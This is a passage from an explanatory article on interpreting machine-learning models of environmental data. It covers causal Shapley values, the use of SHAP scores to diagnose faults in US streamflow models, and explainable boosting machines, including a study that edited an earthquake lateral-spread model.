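Environmental tables could violate the method's other main assumption, that the real effects lie mostly outside the strongest patterns. In a table of daily weather, the strongest pattern is probably the season, which moves temperature, sunshine and evaporation together. Season may be a confounder for some targets, but for crop growth much of that shared movement is the real cause, and spectral boosting would still learn it slowly. Nava and colleagues did not test the method on flood, crop or soil data, so its value there is unknown.

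### What causal Shapley values require

In 2020, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed a different remedy, causal Shapley values, which keep Shapley's formula but define $f_x(S)$ as the average prediction after someone sets the predictors in $S$ to their values, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)]$. Setting one predictor may change others that it affects. The interventional rule leaves the others as they were, while the conditional rule changes any that are correlated with the predictor, even if neither affects the other.

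To calculate this, the analyst must supply knowledge about causes. As in the example of the two yes/no rain gauges, a model reads one of two columns that always agree and ignores the other. Here it reads the first column, the level at an upstream station, and predicts a flood when the level is high. On a high day there is again a credit of ½ to divide.

| What the second column records | Credit for the station's level | Credit for the second column |
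|---|---|---|
| Rain in the hills, which raises the station's level | ¼ | ¼ |
| The level of a neighboring river, which the same storms raise | ½ | 0 |

Both rows have the same model and the same data values. In the first row, making it rain would raise the station's level and therefore the prediction, so rain is given part of the credit. In the second row, raising the neighboring river would not change the station's level.

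An ordering of groups of predictors, such as terrain first, then weather, then soil moisture, is enough; the analyst does not need a complete causal diagram. Within each group, the analyst also has to decide whether the correlations come from a shared cause or from the predictors acting on each other. The data cannot settle these choices in general. The analyst also has to estimate how later predictors respond to earlier ones, which is hard with dozens of correlated columns.

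Even with a correct ordering, the values explain only the model's prediction. In the coal city, setting carbon monoxide to high raises the average prediction from 90 to 114, so its causal Shapley value is 24, the same as before. The method accounts for causal relations among the predictors, but not for a hidden cause that connects a predictor to the target.

### Scores as hypotheses and fault reports

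Some uses of importance scores need no causal claim. The Thessaloniki team kept only the predictors that made up 95% of the total SHAP importance and retrained its models. This reduced the average number of predictors from 27 to 22.7 and lowered $R^2$ by less than 1%. A city that only wants to estimate PM2.5 could save on instruments this way, even though carbon monoxide is a by-product rather than a cause.

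Scores can also point to faults in other models. Husic, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating process deficiencies in large-scale hydrologic models with interpretable machine learning*, studied where two US streamflow models fail. The National Water Model forecasts floods, and the National Hydrologic Model assesses long-term water supply. They trained a random forest, not a boosted model, to predict each streamflow model's accuracy at 4,383 gauges from 48 properties of the land draining to each gauge, and used interventional SHAP values to explain its predictions. They measured accuracy by the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, variability and bias and equals 1 for a perfect forecast.

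The forest explained 47% of the variation in accuracy for the National Water Model and 43% for the other model. Low soil water was the strongest sign of poor forecasts. Accuracy also tended to be lower where lakes covered more than 10% of the catchment, where yearly precipitation was below 900 mm, or where there were more than 5 km of road per square kilometer.

The National Hydrologic Model does not simulate how reservoirs operate, while the National Water Model includes a simple treatment of water passing through them. If the scores reflect real faults in the models, lakes and reservoirs should harm the National Hydrologic Model more, and they did. Husic and colleagues also found that several other leading factors matched weaknesses that hydrologists had identified by other means.

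Husic and colleagues state that their SHAP values reflect correlations and are not necessarily causal. Their leading predictor, soil water content, shows why this matters. They group it with soils and geology, but the researchers who produced the data calculated it from long-term precipitation, evaporation and runoff. A low value may reflect a dry climate as much as a particular soil, so a developer who went straight to the soil equations might be fixing the wrong part. Husic and colleagues occasionally make causal claims despite their warning. For example, they write that the National Water Model would be more accurate for the Seboeis River in Maine if the basin had no lakes. This is a claim about an intervention, but it rests on a model that leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

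The claim is at least easy to check. Developers can improve the treatment of lakes, rerun the streamflow model at the gauges where lakes ranked as the main problem, and see whether the forecasts get better. Zhu and colleagues also describe SHAP values as a way to generate hypotheses, and their hypothesis about dust is specific enough to test. A weather model fine enough to simulate individual clouds can run the same cyclone with different amounts of dust. Zhu and colleagues note that such models take too much computing power to run over decades, but simulating a few storms with optical depths on either side of 0.06 would show whether rain first increases and then declines as dust alone increases.

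## Boosted models whose structure can be read directly

Analysts need importance scores because a model with a thousand trees is too large to read. The alternative is to restrict the trees so that the finished model is simple enough to plot. The best-known boosted model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

### A sum of curves

An EBM has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

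Each $f_j$ is a curve for one predictor, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of predictors. Usually only a few pairs have a surface. The link function $g$ leaves a quantity such as river flow unchanged and converts a probability to log-odds. The documentation for InterpretML, the main software package, describes each curve as a lookup table (*Explainable Boosting Machine*). To make a prediction, the program looks up one number from each curve and surface and adds them.

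The five-tree river model is almost an EBM because each of its trees uses a single predictor. The three rainfall trees add up to one step, from −10.5 below 15 mm to +10.5 above it. The two soil moisture trees add up to a step from −6 to +6. The model's prediction is the starting value of 30 plus the values from these two steps.

Ordinary boosting gives each new tree to whichever predictor reduces the error most. An EBM takes turns:

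1. Start from a constant.
2. Fit a tiny tree to the residuals using only the first predictor, and add a shrunken copy to the model.
3. Update the residuals and do the same with the next predictor, until each has had a turn.
4. Repeat the rotation, often thousands of times, until the error on validation rows stops falling.
5. Add up each predictor's trees to get its curve.

Caruana (2020) explains in a lecture that the program fits the surfaces after freezing the curves. It ranks all feature pairs by how well they match the remaining residuals, then boosts the best pairs in rotation. The user chooses how many pairs to keep.

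The learning rate is so low that the order of the predictors hardly matters. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, since February 2024 the software has by default mixed greedy steps into its rotation through the predictors. These steps can improve accuracy but may change the curves. Setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 turns off the greedy steps.

### Separating curves from surfaces

A surface for soil and rain could also contain the separate effect of rain, so the same predictions could come from different sets of curves. The program therefore moves anything that depends on one predictor alone out of the surface and into that predictor's curve, a step called purification. It also shifts every curve and surface to average zero. Applied to flood-risk tree A, which predicts 80 for heavy rain on wet soil and 0 otherwise, this gives:

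| Soil | Rain | Constant | Soil curve | Rain curve | Surface | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Light | 20 | −20 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Dry | Heavy | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wet | Light | 20 | 20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wet | Heavy | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Without purification, the model could make the same predictions with flat curves for soil and rain and one surface that contained their whole effect. Each variable would then appear to have no effect of its own.

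The usual importance score of a curve is its mean absolute contribution over the $n$ training rows,

$$I_j = \frac1n\sum_{t}|f_j(x_{tj})|,$$

and surfaces are scored in the same way. In the table, soil, rain and their surface each score 20. In the river model, rainfall scores 10.5 and soil moisture 6.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) needs no separate explanation method, because the numbers that explain a prediction are the ones added up to make it. Tree SHAP has to split the effect of an interaction between the two predictors involved, while an EBM reports it separately. However, an EBM's importance score, like the mean absolute SHAP value, measures only how much the model relies on its inputs.

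### Correlated predictors and group scores

Correlation between predictors can also flatten the curves. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) simulated a million rows in which one predictor determined a yes/no target, apart from some noise, and a second was an exact copy of the first. The EBM gave each copy half of the signal and half of the importance. A single boosted model may arbitrarily rely mostly on one copy. The EBM avoids this, but each of its curves is too flat. If flow rises by 2 m³/s per millimeter of rain and two gauges always agree, each gauge's curve rises by only 1 m³/s per millimeter.

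Their remedy is a score for a group $G$ of predictors,

$$I_G = \frac1n\sum_t\Big|\sum_{j\in G} f_j(x_{tj})\Big|,$$

which works like the group score for SHAP values. The analyst can choose groups after training, and they may overlap. The calculation was about ten times as fast as shuffling whole groups.

For the two copies, the group score was twice the score of either one. When the target was instead 1 if $x$ exceeded $z$ and 0 otherwise, the two predictors had opposite effects. The group then scored only slightly more than either member if the predictors were independent. If they were highly correlated, it scored less than either, and its score fell toward zero as the correlation approached 1. Two influential predictors can therefore have a low group score, as could happen with a reservoir's inflow and outflow in a model of whether the water level rises.

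Bosschieter and colleagues also used 1,396 observations of 521 adolescents to predict a measure of depressive symptoms from 154 measurements in nine groups. Five groups scored higher than any single measurement. Only five of the 20 highest-scoring measurements came from the top group, life events and trauma, because the measurements in that group overlap heavily. A model trained on the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had substantial scores. A group's score, like that of a single measurement, does not show what the group adds to the rest.

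In a second case, which covered 105,336 hip-replacement patients, neighborhood characteristics such as income and education were together about eight times as important as race in predicting death within 90 days.

The formula adds only the curves, so it leaves out anything a group contributes through surfaces.

### Confidence intervals for the curves

A curve may have a dip that would disappear with a new sample of data. InterpretML draws error bars by training 16 models on different subsets of the rows and measuring how much their curves vary. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive intervals from a single model by changing how boosting combines its trees. In place of a running sum, the model keeps a running average:

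$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b,$$

where $t_b$ is the newest tree for a predictor and $\lambda$ the learning rate. Each tree fits what the average has not yet explained, so the average settles at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the true curve, or half of it when $\lambda = 1$. The method then scales it back up.

Unlike ordinary boosting, this version has a known limit, in which each point on a curve is a weighted sum of the training targets. If the noise in the targets is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of that point is $\sigma$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The program groups the predictor's values into a few hundred bins, so the computation needed for an interval does not grow with the number of rows.

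Unless the learning rate is very small, the proof for the fastest version assumes that the predictors' signals do not overlap, an assumption Fang and colleagues call "admittedly strong". A second version leaves out a predictor's own curve when computing the residuals for that predictor. It requires only that no two predictors group the rows in nearly the same way, though two gauges that always agree would violate this condition. The proofs also assume independent rows, so intervals for daily flows or neighboring fields would probably be too narrow.

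In simulations with 1,000 rows and 5 to 20 predictors, the second version's 95% intervals had about 95% coverage, while intervals from 250 retrained EBMs had only 29% to 51%. The comparison is probably unfair, because the test seems to have checked whether intervals contained single noisy observations, whereas retraining measures only the uncertainty in the model. With five predictors, the retrained EBMs' intervals were 0.39 wide and their typical prediction error was 0.51. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval that narrow contains 29% of them, which matches the reported coverage. The ordinary EBMs also predicted better. With 20 predictors, their error was 0.58, against 1.00 for the second version.

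On four real tables with 95 to 127 predictors, coverage was again close to 95%, and the new method trained in under 30 seconds on each. An ordinary EBM needed about an hour for the largest table. The two methods had similar errors on three of the tables, but on the largest the paper lists an error of 0.142 for the new method and 0.013 for the EBM.

### Correcting a model of earthquake damage

Lateral spreading happens when strong shaking makes wet, sandy ground behave somewhat like a liquid and slide sideways, often toward a river. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand, 3,055 of which had moved by more than 0.3 m. The five predictors were groundwater depth, peak ground acceleration (the strongest shaking, in units of gravity,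 g), elevation, slope and distance to the nearest river. The model had five curves and ten surfaces.

Some of the curves contradicted physics. Shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely, but the curve was negative for depths under 0.7 m. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had spread. The curve for shaking peaked near 0.46 g and became strongly negative above 0.51 g. For strong shaking and shallow groundwater together, the interaction surface subtracted a further 0.7 from the log-odds, which halves the odds of spreading. Only two of the 35 sites in that region had spread. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a factor missing from the dataset, such as soil type, protected these sites.

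They edited the model without retraining it. For groundwater and shaking, they chose the parts of each curve that made physical sense, fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to them, and used it for the whole range. For distance to the river, they drew a single step. They then built a replacement for each surface that combined two of these predictors by adding the two edited curves and rescaling the result. They used the replacement only in cells where it differed from the original by more than 40% of the original's range, about 12% of the cells for groundwater and shaking.

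| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of peak ground acceleration | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Importance of distance to river with acceleration | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Test accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The surface for distance and acceleration became the most important term, ahead of the one for elevation and acceleration, which had ranked first with a score of 0.78. The data stayed the same and the researchers' expectations produced the new shapes, so these changes are not new evidence about earthquakes. The edits also partly undo purification, because a sum of two curves contains no interaction. The edited surfaces now include some of the predictors' separate effects, so their scores no longer measure interaction alone.

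The edits corrected 56 test predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by predicting spreading where none occurred. One such site lay 90 m from a river and shook at 0.52 g but did not spread. The original model got it right because its surface for distance and acceleration contributed −3.7, which makes no physical sense. The edited model's surface contributed +3.2, and its prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the way the edited model reached its prediction and suggest that the original model was right for the wrong reason.

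Whether the edits are worth five points of accuracy depends on where an engineer will use the model. The odd shapes may stand in for real differences in soil in Christchurch, but in another city they could be dangerous, since they would lower the forecast where shaking is strongest. All the sites come from one earthquake, so the study cannot show that the edited model would do better elsewhere.

SHAP plots of an XGBoost model and a random forest showed the same implausible effect of strong shaking, so noticing it did not require a readable model. The EBM's advantage was that the researchers could find the faulty part and replace it. Analysts can also force a curve to rise or fall during training, but InterpretML recommends correcting it afterwards because a correlated predictor may take over the unwanted pattern during training and hide it.

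### Accuracy against unrestricted boosting

On the Christchurch test sites, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the original EBM. Larger comparisons also favor unrestricted boosting once the models are tuned. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuing benchmark of 51 tables, with ratings on the Elo scale from chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give ratings from the fall of 2026:

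| Model | Default settings | Tuned, with several versions combined |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 |

With default settings, the EBM performs as well as XGBoost and LightGBM. After tuning, its rating corresponds to an expected win over LightGBM on about 29% of tables. The difference in error is smaller than this win rate suggests. On average, the best method's error was 20.6% below the EBM's and 17.1% below LightGBM's. Large neural networks pretrained on many other tables produced most of those best results and now lead the ranking, with ratings up to 1,957.

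Erickson and colleagues included only tables for which a random split is appropriate, so the ratings do not measure how an EBM compares on unseen rivers or future years. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also use, has splits by group and by time, but its ranking does not include EBMs.

Restricting interactions to pairs reduces accuracy most where three or more predictors act together. Fang and colleagues tested EBMs and their own version of them with data on air quality, wine quality and obesity. Both had larger errors than random forests and ordinary gradient boosting. They attribute the larger errors to interactions.

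### Understanding a model part by part

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that climate science needs models that researchers can understand component by component. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing that a model passed a test. Statistical understanding, where they place SHAP, means knowing how a model's outputs vary with its inputs. Component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model causes a success or an error.

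Their examples come mainly from physical climate models. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues investigated why atmospheric models wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat northward in the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds and replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, which corrected the direction. A table of input importances would not have identified the faulty part.

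Machine learning models can have such parts too. One group built the conservation of energy into the layers of a neural network that imitates convection. This network was less accurate than an unconstrained one in the climate they were trained on, but more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. But this example also weakens the case for components, because a third network that was only penalized for breaking the conservation laws also did well in the warmer climate. O'Loughlin and colleagues reply that built-in physics gives a stronger reason for trust, since researchers know why the answer is consistent.

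O'Loughlin and colleagues do not discuss EBMs, but the Christchurch edits come close to what they recommend, because the researchers traced an error to particular curves and surfaces and replaced them. The resemblance is limited because a cloud scheme represents a physical process, whereas an EBM's curve for groundwater represents whatever pattern in the data the model did not attribute to the other columns.

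That pattern can come from a proxy. In the city where unrecorded coal burning causes the smog, an EBM would draw a step of −24 to +24 for carbon monoxide. The plot would describe the model exactly, but filtering out the gas would not reduce the smog. In Christchurch, Hsiao and colleagues think elevation stands in for soil conditions or closeness to rivers. They could see the curve for elevation and every surface that used it, but left them unedited because they had no physical expectation to compare them with.
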